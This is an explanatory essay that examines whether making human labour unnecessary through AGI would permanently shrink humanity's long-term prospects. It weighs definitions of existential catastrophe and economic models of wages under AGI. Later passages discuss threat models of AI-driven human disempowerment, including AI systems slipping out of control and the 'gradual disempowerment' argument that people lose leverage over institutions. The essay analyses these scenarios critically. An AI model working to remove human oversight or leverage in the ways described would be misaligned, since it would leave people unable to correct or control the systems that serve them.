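# Would a future without necessary human labour limit humanity's long-term prospects?

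## What the claim says: labour, necessity and long-term prospects

A post-labour economy is one that could produce everything it produces without human labour, even if some people still choose to work. Every known society has depended on human labour, and economists treat it as a basic input to production, along with land and capital. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over much of the heavy physical work, and computers have taken over calculation and a growing part of office work. Many people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can, to take over the rest.

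Some writers look forward to a future without necessary human labour. Paul Lafargue defended a right to be lazy in the 1880s, and later post-work writers have wanted to abolish compulsory toil. Others fear that a species nobody needs has no real future. Their claim, at its simplest, is that making human labour unnecessary would permanently reduce humanity's long-term prospects.

Almost every word in the claim has more than one meaning. "Labour" may or may not include unpaid care, "unnecessary" doesn't specify for what or to whom, and "humanity" might mean only the people now alive or also include minds that nobody has built yet. The claim usually contains an unstated "necessarily" as well. A reader can consistently accept it on one set of meanings and reject it on another.

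### Labour, work and employment

In the sense the claim requires, labour is human effort, manual or mental, that produces something others want or rely on, whether or not anyone pays for it. Employment is the paid part of labour. A man who washes, feeds and watches over his wife through her dementia is labouring just as much as a nurse who does the same for a salary, though only the nurse's effort is counted in the national accounts. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out a century ago that when a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, national income falls even though the same housework gets done.

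So employment could end without labour ending. A country could lose every paid job and still depend on its people to bring up children and sit with the dying. Even a correct forecast about jobs therefore covers only part of human labour.

"Work" in ordinary English covers all of this, as well as effort that nobody else wants, such as an amateur's violin practice. Hannah Arendt used the word more narrowly in *The Human Condition* (1958), distinguishing work from labour and action. She defined labour as the effort needed to sustain bodily life, such as growing food, cooking, cleaning and nursing. People use up its products almost at once and must start again the next day. Work, in her sense, produces lasting things, such as a table, a house or a poem, which together form a world that people can share. Action is what people say and do among one another in public life.

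Arendt's distinction doesn't match the definition above. She would class making a table as work, but in the wider sense it is also labour if somebody wants the table. This matters to the claim because machines could end labour in Arendt's sense without ending work or action. A woman who no longer has to do the laundry or the payroll could still build boats and stand for the town council. The wider sense sets a harder test, because in a post-labour economy nobody would rely on her boats either.

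The boundary of necessary labour is hard to draw because people want some things specifically from other humans, such as a friend's company, a priest's blessing or a tennis match between two people. As long as that demand lasts, some human labour stays necessary, however capable machines are.

### Unnecessary for what, and to whom

The claim that labour is "unnecessary" is incomplete until it specifies what labour is unnecessary for. Arguments about a post-labour economy mostly rely on three answers, and people easily shift between them.

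Human labour is *economically unnecessary* when output and its growth would barely change if everyone stopped working permanently. The definition covers all workers at once because a single worker can be unnecessary while human labour is still needed. When a surgeon retires, for example, the hospital can carry out as many operations as before because her colleagues take on her patients. Human surgery as a whole would be economically unnecessary only if hospitals could carry out about as many operations after every surgeon had stopped working.

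The labour share, a common statistic, is the fraction of national income that goes to people as pay for work. It does not measure how much an economy depends on human labour, because a small share is compatible with both total dependence and very little. Suppose that output follows the rule Y = K^0.9 × L^0.1, where L is human labour and K is everything else, including compute, the computing resources on which AI systems run. In a competitive market, labour then earns a tenth of national income, but output falls to zero if everyone stops working. Suppose instead that Y = K + L, with K nine times as large as L. Labour again earns a tenth, but output would fall by only a tenth if everyone stopped working.

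Labour is *unnecessary for purpose* when people can have lives they find worthwhile without doing work that others need. If a machine could do everything for the man caring for his wife, and leave her just as content, output would not fall. But we would still not know how he would spend his days or whether he would find them worthwhile. He might feel bereft, relieved or quite possibly both, and production figures would not show which.

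Labour is *unnecessary for society's functioning* when firms, states and cultures can run, defend and renew themselves without human participation. A conscript in peacetime adds next to nothing to output and may find no purpose in drill, but a government that fights its wars with conscripts cannot fight if they refuse. That gives them leverage, the power a group has because others would lose something if it withdrew its cooperation. If the same government acquires an army of autonomous weapons, conscripts lose this leverage, even if their families grow richer in the same year.

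Labour can be economically necessary without meeting the other conditions, and it can meet one of them without being economically necessary. A clerk may be indispensable to her firm but ready to resign the day she wins the lottery, in which case the economy needs her labour but she does not need it for purpose. Jurors add little to output, but a trial by jury cannot happen without them. An unpaid carer's work may be essential to his wife but not to the finance ministry, so the question must also specify to whom labour is necessary. A finding that labour is economically unnecessary therefore implies nothing by itself about purpose or about who runs the state, and an argument that draws either conclusion from it has to supply the connection.

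### What it would mean to lose the future

The language of long-term prospects comes from the study of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, wrote in 2013 that an existential risk threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorted the ways this could happen by their relation to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum. His four classes are:

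- human extinction, before humanity reaches maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets there;
- flawed realisation, in which it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later wrecks them.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". On his account, that potential is lost when only bad futures remain possible. These could be a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

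Of these headings, flawed realisation and Ord's dystopia best fit a post-labour economy, in which everything might work while something essential was missing. Permanent stagnation fits poorly, since machines that can do all human work would presumably keep inventing things. It would fit only if technical progress stopped when people stopped working on it. The claim therefore needs evidence of lasting harm, and lower wages or a bored generation would not be enough. Ord estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so a wretched century from which people recovered would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe.

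*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts permanent human disempowerment as an extreme endpoint in its own right, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. In this scenario, humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people might stay alive and prosperous throughout. Whether prosperous people without influence have lost most of their future or only one valuable part of it is a question about values. Ord's definition of dystopia would include them only if their world also held little of value.

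The word "potential" is also hard to apply when a loss might be reversed. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity a slight chance of ever escaping. The takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe, since it is the kind of event one would want to prevent. But if people do escape and recover, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, so that potential is no longer treated as something a species either has or lacks. Expected value here is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

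The most careful version of this idea is the one that Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works out. Lightly simplified, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. Greaves thinks 90% would do for α and that 50% would also be reasonable. Put the value after extinction at 0 and the present expected value at 100. An event that brings the expectation down to 40 destroys 60% of what was at stake, so it is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold and falls short of one at 90%.

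The "if" in that formula covers both events that cause a loss of prospects and events that only reveal one. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future collapses, but the takeover had already done the damage. She therefore prefers to ask what an event would bring about rather than what it would reveal. The disappearance of human labour could do either. If AI systems had already slipped out of anyone's control, mass redundancy might be one of the first visible signs of the loss without being its cause. The claim under test is that redundancy itself does the harm.

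Greaves also points out that a definition based only on expected value does not require permanence. In her example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, they leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction. Bostrom includes permanence in his definition, Ord intends it, and claims about a post-labour future nearly always assume it. The workable notion of permanence is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically, even if not strictly, impossible to change. Greaves describes another dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing, and she still counts its arrival as an existential catastrophe.

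### Whose future, and compared with what

Bostrom's phrase about intelligent life that began on Earth is deliberately broad, and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for much the same thing. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord says that his focus on humans does not exclude other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greaves goes further, arguing that our replacement by another kind of being, even an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided those beings had the intelligence and capacity for welfare that make human survival matter so much.

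The claim changes with the meaning of "humanity". If it means the people now alive, most of the evidence concerns a generation that trained for jobs and built its self-respect on them, and has little to do with the long term. If it includes their biological descendants, the question becomes how people would live if they had never expected anyone to need their work. If it also includes successor minds, a future in which machines do everything and only a few humans remain might still realise most of what was possible, provided the machines are conscious. The claim is most plausible when "humanity" means human beings and their descendants. Anyone who reads it that way should acknowledge a special concern for humans, which is a respectable position.

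Whether a future falls short also depends on the baseline it is compared with, and there are at least three candidates. A post-labour world might be pleasant, safe and rather aimless, and stay that way for as long as the Earth lasts. The numbers below are invented, with extinction at 0 and this world at 40.

| Baseline | Its value | How the aimless world compares |
|---|---|---|
| Life as it is today, carried forward | 20 | Twice as good |
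| The expected value of the future beforehand | 50 | A loss of 20% |
| The best future open to humanity | 1,000 | A loss of 96% |

The same world can count as an improvement, a disappointment or an existential catastrophe, depending on how humanity's potential is measured. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as using the best case, which has the strange result that any failure to bring about something wonderful is a catastrophe. Greaves also objects that the best case almost never becomes strictly impossible, so on a literal reading almost nothing would destroy our potential. She rejects measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy from now on, since many of the scenarios people worry about are bad precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow such a policy.

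The expected value beforehand is the most defensible of these, but it needs care here because many people already believe that machines will make labour unnecessary. Their estimate of the future's expected value already includes that outcome, so its arrival would hardly change the estimate, however bad it was. Greaves discusses a version of this puzzle for catastrophes that everyone already knows about, and one answer she offers is to use the probabilities that held before the event. Here that means comparing the post-labour future with one in which people's labour stays necessary. That comparison is still not quite clean, because a world that still needs miners and surgeons could be either of two futures with different drawbacks. Either its machines cannot do those jobs, and it therefore lacks whatever else such machines would have brought, or its people have agreed to hold the machines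 back.

No choice of baseline removes disagreement about what counts as "value", which these definitions leave to the reader. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how scholars should study existential risk, objects that a definition built on lost value ties the subject to the values of whoever applies it. The objection is especially strong for labour. A person who thinks that usefulness to others is a large part of a good life and a person who thinks it a regrettable necessity will interpret "value" differently, so they may agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened.

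### How strong is "necessarily"?

People who make the claim rarely say how tightly they think redundancy and loss go together. Three strengths are worth separating.

On the *strict* reading, human labour cannot, even in principle, become unnecessary without worsening humanity's long-term prospects. On the *practical* reading, a better outcome is conceivable, but as things stand, people's desire for status and security and the pressure on states and firms to keep up with their rivals will prevent it. On the *default* reading, humanity's prospects are likely to worsen unless somebody acts to prevent it.

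One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the strict reading. Ten thousand people could live on an island where machines grow the food, set broken bones and guard the coast. The islanders own the machines in equal shares, vote on what they may do, and can switch any of them off. They bring up children, quarrel, study, race boats, and found new settlements when they want to. The machines could run the island without them, and nothing in the islanders' lives depends on anybody needing their labour. The description is consistent, and it is hard to see how these people have lost most of their future.

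A defender of the strict reading can reply that the islanders' lives are worth little, however they feel about them, because nobody needs what they do. But that reply has to hold for every possible life, including that of the retired surgeon who says her best decade began after her last operation. If the defender defines a valuable life as a useful one, the strict claim becomes true by definition and is no longer a claim about the world.

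The island example does not refute the other readings, because something can be possible and still be unlikely to last. Suppose that a neighbouring island spends nothing on its residents and everything on more machines, and that after thirty years it is strong enough to take what it likes. The happy island was possible but did not last, which is the kind of failure the practical reading describes. A counterexample to that reading would have to survive rivals and ambitious insiders, and establishing that it could takes evidence about how people and institutions behave. The default reading is even harder to refute, because it already allows that some islands turn out well. If nine in ten went wrong when nobody planned for the change, the tenth would be worth studying but would not refute the default reading.

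Conversely, evidence that things tend to go badly supports the default reading but leaves the strict one as implausible as before. Showing that a bad outcome is likely gives us a reason to act, without showing that acting is futile.

### The form of the argument

With the terms in place, we can write the claim out as an argument:

1. *Redundancy.* Human labour becomes unnecessary in some stated sense.
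2. *Bridge premise.* If labour is unnecessary in that sense, humanity loses something that makes up a large part of the value of its future.
3. *Permanence premise.* Humanity cannot later recover what it has lost.
4. *Conclusion.* Humanity's long-term potential is permanently and drastically smaller.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "unnecessary" means the same thing in both lines. It can be no stronger than the weakest premise. If the bridging premise holds only by default, the argument cannot show that the conclusion holds in every possible case.

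Navigation at sea is a good test case because hardly anyone has strong feelings about it. Satellite positioning made it unnecessary for ships' officers to find their position with a sextant and the stars, which is an example of redundancy. The bridge premise would be that once nobody needs the skill, officers stop learning it, and a navy loses its fallback if the satellites fail. Something like this happened when the United States Naval Academy cut its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s. The permanence premise would be that nobody could then bring the skill back. This was false, because the almanacs, the textbooks and people who knew how to use them were still there, and the Academy reintroduced lessons in 2015. If all of those had been lost, the permanence premise would have been true too, and the navy would have had no way to recover its fallback.

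The example also shows how the meaning of "unnecessary" can shift. Satellites made the sextant unnecessary for ordinary voyages, but not for voyages on which the satellites fail. An admiral who understood the technology could still have confused these two senses and wrongly concluded that no voyage needed a sextant.

Sienicki and Sienicki break the route to permanent disempowerment into similar stages: AI systems take over consequential authority, people's meaningful agency erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They argue that each step needs its own evidence or theory. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The framework is conceptual, and they do not estimate how likely any step is. Likewise, showing convincingly that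 machines can do every job would establish that human labour is economically redundant, but it would not support the bridge or permanence premises.

The main views diverge at different steps of the argument. Some economists who model wages under AGI doubt that human labour would ever become completely redundant. Writers on gradual disempowerment assume that it would, and argue that this would limit humanity's prospects because people would lose leverage. Defenders of post-work life reject the claim that losing necessary work would limit those prospects by depriving people of purpose, and many of them think that freedom from such work would expand humanity's prospects.

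## The view that human labour keeps some economic value

Many economists who study AGI doubt that it would make human work worthless. They think growth could stop depending on people while people still sell their labour, perhaps for more than they earn now. If they are right, the redundancy premise is true only in the sense that growth would not need human labour.

### An economy that grows on compute

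*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest model of such an economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of work that people do with some finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. Under this definition, replacing people is always possible but may not be worthwhile. For example, a machine therapist might need an enormous, though still finite, amount of compute to make up for its lack of a human touch. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

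The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to do what one person does. If α is 50, then 100 units of compute do the work of two people.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, according to what happens when its quantity stops growing. If *bottleneck* work stops growing, either the economy cannot keep growing or the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. If *supplementary* work stops growing, the rest of the economy can keep growing and the price of that work stays within bounds. He suggests that this kind includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

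In the model, compute eventually enters all bottleneck work. Suppose that machines produced energy and only people delivered goods. As compute grew, energy output would keep growing but deliveries would not, so an extra unit of energy would be worth far less than an extra delivery. The compute's owners would then gain by moving some of it into deliveries. The same incentive applies to every bottleneck that machines have not yet entered. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, because nobody gains enough from expanding it.

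From then on, a worker is interchangeable with some quantity of compute. If a nurse does work that would otherwise take 50 units, employing her frees 50 units for other uses, so she adds to output exactly what 50 more units would have added. When all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + c₁H₁ + c₂H₂ + …)

where Q is now the economy's total compute, A is the output from one unit of it, H₁ is the number of people with the first kind of skill, and c₁ is the compute needed to replace one of them at the task where replacing them takes the most. Supplementary work that stays human adds one more term, which is smaller than the output of the compute that could replace those workers. Even if people and machines multiplied each other's output before AGI, their contributions now simply add up, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute.

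Wages follow from the same calculation. In a competitive market, the nurse earns A × 50, the value of the compute she saves. If she asked for more, the hospital would buy compute instead. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated keep their jobs because they earn less than it would cost to replace them. A hotel might have a human receptionist only because so many people want the job.

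Wages level off while compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. At the upper estimate, ten billion brains would perform 10^28 operations a second, which would cap labour's share at about one part in 10^26.

In a hypothetical town, 100 workers each earn $30,000, or $3 million in total, and compute earns another $3 million, so the labour share is 50%. Years later the workers still earn $30,000 each, but compute earns $300 million, so the labour share has fallen to about 1%. If output is additive, as in the long run of Restrepo's model, a permanent walkout by all 100 workers would have halved the town's income at the start but would now reduce it by only about 1%. As Restrepo puts it, "we would not be missed".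 The town's growth rate also comes to depend almost entirely on compute. If income from compute grows by 10% a year, total income grows by 5% a year at the start and by 9.9% at the end.

He extends the model to research. If compute can also do scientific work, the growth of compute determines how fast technology improves, and the economy can keep growing exponentially even as the population shrinks. Growth becomes explosive only if the supply of compute grows explosively. If the model is right, the end of human research would not bring permanent stagnation.

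### What the result on wages assumes

Restrepo also claims that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. To prove this, he imagines moving 1% of workers, with the usual mix of skills, into a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much as they did in the old economy. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their post-AGI wages. If those wages were lower than their old ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges production so that no such move can raise output, so their post-AGI wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

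The proof assumes that markets are competitive and pay people what they add to output. It also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that 1% of the workforce can run a working copy of the old economy at 1% of its size. Above all, it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed farmland, it would have to outbid the AGI economy for that land. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents combined would still rise, though people who own no land might not share in that gain.

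The result concerns total wages, so it does not guarantee any individual's wage. A bookkeeper whose skills could all be replaced using very little compute would earn very little, even if surgeons gained more than bookkeepers lost.

In *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers would start from an economy that is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt the assumption of constant returns, because materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AGI can do. The assumption may fail for consumers too, since people buy goods in different proportions as they get richer.

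Their other main doubt concerns the supply of compute. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. If compute stopped growing while it was still expensive, the economy could settle at a point where machines can do most jobs but people still do many of them because human labour costs less. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at many visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year.

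One point in their comment implies that growth without labour requires less than AGI in Restrepo's sense. Spectators may always want human athletes, so perhaps no amount of compute could replace a footballer. But the economy could still grow indefinitely without more footballers, so machines would need to take over only enough work to keep output growing.

### Four grades of "economically unnecessary"

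Economists who disagree about whether AGI would make labour unnecessary are often talking about different conditions. At least four need separate names:

- *Growth without labour:* the economy can keep growing without human work.
- *Vanishing share:* wages make up close to none of national income.
- *Wage below subsistence:* people cannot live on what they can earn.
- *No buyer:* nobody would pay for human labour at any price.

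If nobody would buy human labour at any price, the other three conditions hold as well. Otherwise, some of the conditions can hold without the others. Before the Industrial Revolution, most farm labourers lived near subsistence even though output depended almost entirely on them, so a very low wage does not show that workers are dispensable. Conversely, the town's workers earn what they always did even though they are nearly dispensable.

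In Restrepo's model, the economy can grow without labour, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and there is no general fall in wages. Some economists dispute even the claim that growth can continue without labour. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, notes that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects or walking through a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. He changes one assumption in the model, so that no amount of compute can do certain essential physical tasks. People and machines then still make each other more productive, and labour's share settles at a positive level, one half in his numerical example.

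The result depends on the assumption that no amount of compute can automate physical work. When Bara assumes instead that physical work needs ten million times as much compute as mental work, machines take over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92, and the labour share then falls to zero. His figures are rough estimates, but they show that a very high compute requirement delays Restrepo's conclusion without changing it. Human brains control physical work with finite resources, so it is hard to defend the assumption that machines would need infinite compute for it. A permanent ceiling on compute is more plausible, and Bara shows that this could also keep people in work.

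Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the bottleneck is checking. AI agents can produce almost unlimited output, they argue, but it has value only if somebody can confirm that an agent did the right thing and will take responsibility for it. That takes human time, which cannot grow as fast as compute. They think using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two may share the same blind spots. Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out this bottleneck, since checking is a kind of work and his AGI can do all work. The two models therefore differ on whether people could ever have good reason to trust a machine's check that no human has checked. If they could, people might still sign off on work for legal reasons, but growth would no longer depend on it.

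### Comparative advantage and the living wage

The best-known reason for expecting people to keep their jobs is comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. It can have one even if its partner is better at making everything.

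Suppose that in an hour an AI system can read 100 medical scans or write 10 care plans, while a nurse can read one scan or write one plan. The system is far better at both, but a plan takes it as long as ten scans, while a plan takes the nurse only as long as one. If she writes a plan, the system has six more minutes to read ten scans that would otherwise have waited. Her hour is worth ten scans to whoever runs the system, so both sides can gain from hiring her. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point about a radiologist, since compute used on the cases that need most judgement can't be used on thousands of routine ones.

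The nurse's pay depends on what ten scans are worth. At $5 a scan, she can earn up to $50 an hour. If cheap compute lowers the price to five cents, she can earn at most 50 cents an hour. She still gains from the trade, because reading scans herself would bring in only five cents. Whether she can afford food depends on whether its price has fallen too, which Ricardo's principle doesn't determine.

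Econlib cites Restrepo for the idea that wages fall as compute gets cheap, but in his model the real price of compute settles above zero and average wages do not fall below their old level. Wages in general would collapse only if something other than compute and skill were scarce.

Horses are the usual example used to warn that comparative advantage may not protect human workers. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, and that the number of farm horses and mules then fell to roughly 3 million by 1960. Horses must have kept some comparative advantage over tractors throughout, but their numbers still fell because their work became worth less than their feed.

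Defenders of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, give three reasons why people differ from horses. Engines could replace horses almost perfectly, but AI cannot replace people perfectly. People become more productive when they get better tools, which horses cannot use. And people own the machines, so they will spend some of the gains on things that other people make. The defenders concede that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough to eat, and they call their case plausible rather than deductive.

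In the LessWrong exchange over *What about the horses*, a critic instead objects that textbook examples of trade assume a fixed number of workers, which was false of engines and would be false of AIs. If the nurse's hospital can copy its system as often as it likes, the six minutes she saves are no longer precious. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer of them than before, and that no economic law creates as many jobs as there are people who want them. These replies work against anyone who treats comparative advantage as a guarantee, but they don't show that wages will fall below subsistence. That would require a further argument about what stays scarce.

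Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* supplies that argument, using a standard rule for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

A stands for technology, L for labour, K for capital and W for land or any other input that investment cannot expand. The exponents add up to one. Because AGI can do all the work people do, L counts people and AI workers together. If c, the exponent on W, is 0.2, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while W stays fixed, each worker's contribution falls to about a quarter of what it was. Technology then has to become four times as productive to keep wages level.

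Technological progress might keep wages up for a time, since AI would speed up research, but technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, additional AI workers would keep pushing wages down. In a purely human economy, wages stop falling at subsistence level, because hungry people die or have fewer children and labour becomes scarce again. With AGI, wages would stop falling only at the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

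The long-run argument is sound if some essential input is fixed and nobody limits the number of AI workers, but it doesn't establish when wages would fall below subsistence. The essay puts the chance of that at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These estimates are guesses rather than results of the equation, and they also take into account laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer human workers.

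### Paying for people because they are people

That preference is the main reason to think that there will always be some demand for human labour. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for work in which a person's involvement is part of what the customer is paying for.

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay in a technology business newsletter, predicts an economy for human labour "precisely because it is labor". It argues that a commodity any robot could make will not impress a lover, and that plentiful AI art may raise the price of human art. Podcasts and other content made by a person can also give an audience something in common, whereas a chatbot gives everyone a different answer. The essay's strongest argument is against pessimists who predict that people will still envy their neighbours in a world of plenty. If the worse parts of human nature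 survive, the better parts should too, including the wish for one another's company.

Its author admits that a professional podcaster may be biased on this question. Courtship is also an awkward example for an argument about jobs, because it is usually unpaid. The wish for human company may preserve much unpaid labour without supporting anyone's wages.

How much paid work could this preference sustain? The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), first builds the best case he can for a high labour share. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

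u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of things machines make and L is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people no more than one. But the supply of human services is limited, and anyone with a warehouse full of machine-made goods gets almost nothing from doubling it. With L fixed at 1, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A mild taste for human performance can thus bring nearly all income to performers. Labour is also a luxury in this example, in the economist's sense that people spend a larger fraction of their budget on it as they get richer.

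Trammell then argues that it probably won't happen. Other things will stay scarce as well, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and anything under patent. Some machine-made goods keep their value however many there are, because people use them to compete. A country wants more weapons when its rival doubles its own, and competitors likewise want more lawyers and advertising when their rivals have more. The very rich can also compete for status by owning the most capital, and that competition employs nobody.

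He also doubts that people will run out of new things to want from machines. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and that singers would then earn nearly all income. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other firms kept inventing drinks, even though many people love the original and the company controls its supply.

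His most radical objection is that human services would compete with machines for people's time as well as their money. Today people buy most human services because they need the result. If they bought them only for the human touch, they would have to spend time enjoying it. Suppose an hour of machine-made entertainment gives 1.2 units of satisfaction and an hour with a human performer gives one. Nobody would then go to the human show, even if it were free. If everything people sell were like this, human labour would have no buyer at any price. The argument is strong for taxi rides but weak for services valued mostly for who provides them, such as confession to one's own priest.

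Albrecht replies that having no buyer at all is an extreme condition, because it means that no spending anywhere pays for any human work, from the farmer's to that of the person who cleans the shop. In Albrecht's example, AI takes over 85% of spending completely and human work makes up at least 30% of the value of the rest, so the labour share is at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it holds only if both invented figures are right. It also hardly contradicts Forethought, since Trammell says that a labour share stuck below 5% would have much the same consequences as one that went to zero.

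The evidence on tastes partly supports Albrecht. He reports that American industries that buy the most software pay workers 67% of the value they add, against 55% in those that buy the least, and that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of the historical shift in spending towards services. He also cites, in support of Imas, experiments in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had. The experiments are the most direct evidence because they compare human and machine work of the same kind, but they measure a premium on single objects, which can be large even when the market is small. The figures on industries and services come from a period in which no machine could nurse or teach, so they can't show whether people preferred human workers or had no alternative. Trammell cites research on the same recent history showing that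 richer Americans do spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share fell anyway because firms kept finding new uses for machines.

The models therefore support quite different versions of the redundancy premise:

| Model | Growth without labour | Vanishing share | Wage below subsistence | No buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Yes | Yes | Not on average | No |
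| Epoch AI, with fixed land | Yes | Yes | Yes, eventually | No |
| Forethought, mild taste for human services | Yes | No, the share rises | No | No |
| Forethought, with time costs on everything people sell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bara, with tasks no machine can do | No | No | No | No |
| Catalini and colleagues | No | Not settled | Not settled | No |

### From a lower price to a lost future

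If the economy can grow without human labour, humanity's wealth no longer depends on how many people there are or how hard they work. This takes nothing from anyone, and it appears to widen the range of futures open to humanity.

A vanishing share need not harm workers either. The town's workers can buy what they bought before, and if they own some of the compute they are much richer. Having only 1% leaves them worse off only if somebody else owns the $300 million and uses it in ways that harm them or shut them out. Trammell does expect full automation to concentrate wealth, but that depends on who owns the capital, and different ownership would change the outcome without changing anyone's wage.

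Wages below subsistence would be lethal for people with nothing else to live on, but a retired couple with savings can live well even if nobody would hire them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse and most people to become vastly better off, because people can also get income from investments. Their company has an interest in automation, and their argument doesn't cover people without savings or investments, but the logic is right. Falling wages would lead to destitution only if many people owned too little and neither governments nor anyone else made up the difference. That destitution would also have to be permanent to limit humanity's long-term potential.

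Workers' loss of power could also affect humanity's long-term prospects, even if no one is poor. When the town's workers could cut its income in half by walking out, the owners of the compute had a strong reason to listen to them. The owners have much less reason to listen if a walkout would cut that income by only 1%, even if every worker still earns $30,000.

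## The view that society serves people only because it needs them

The strongest argument that humanity's future would suffer if human labour were no longer needed is that firms and governments look after people largely because they depend on them, and that goodwill alone would not keep them doing so once the dependence ended. The owners of a company town might go on treating its workers well after a strike could no longer hurt them, but on this view they would not do so in the long run. The argument does not assume that anyone is malicious or that machines rebel.

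Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set it out most fully. They call the process *gradual disempowerment*, to distinguish it from the better-known scenarios in which AI systems seize control suddenly. Their case has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
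3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures elsewhere worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to stay alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

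The argument depends mostly on the second step. A drug company that wanted to hide a dangerous side effect would need chemists, statisticians and sales staff to go along with it. Any of them could refuse, leak the file or work slowly. The company also has to pay them enough to live on. If AI systems did all the work, the company could hide the side effect without persuading anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of influence because no society has ever lacked it.

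If human labour were no longer needed, people could also lose influence as voters and consumers, because this explicit influence depends partly on the implicit influence they have as workers. Most people buy things with their wages, and an election result takes effect only because officials, police and soldiers act on it.

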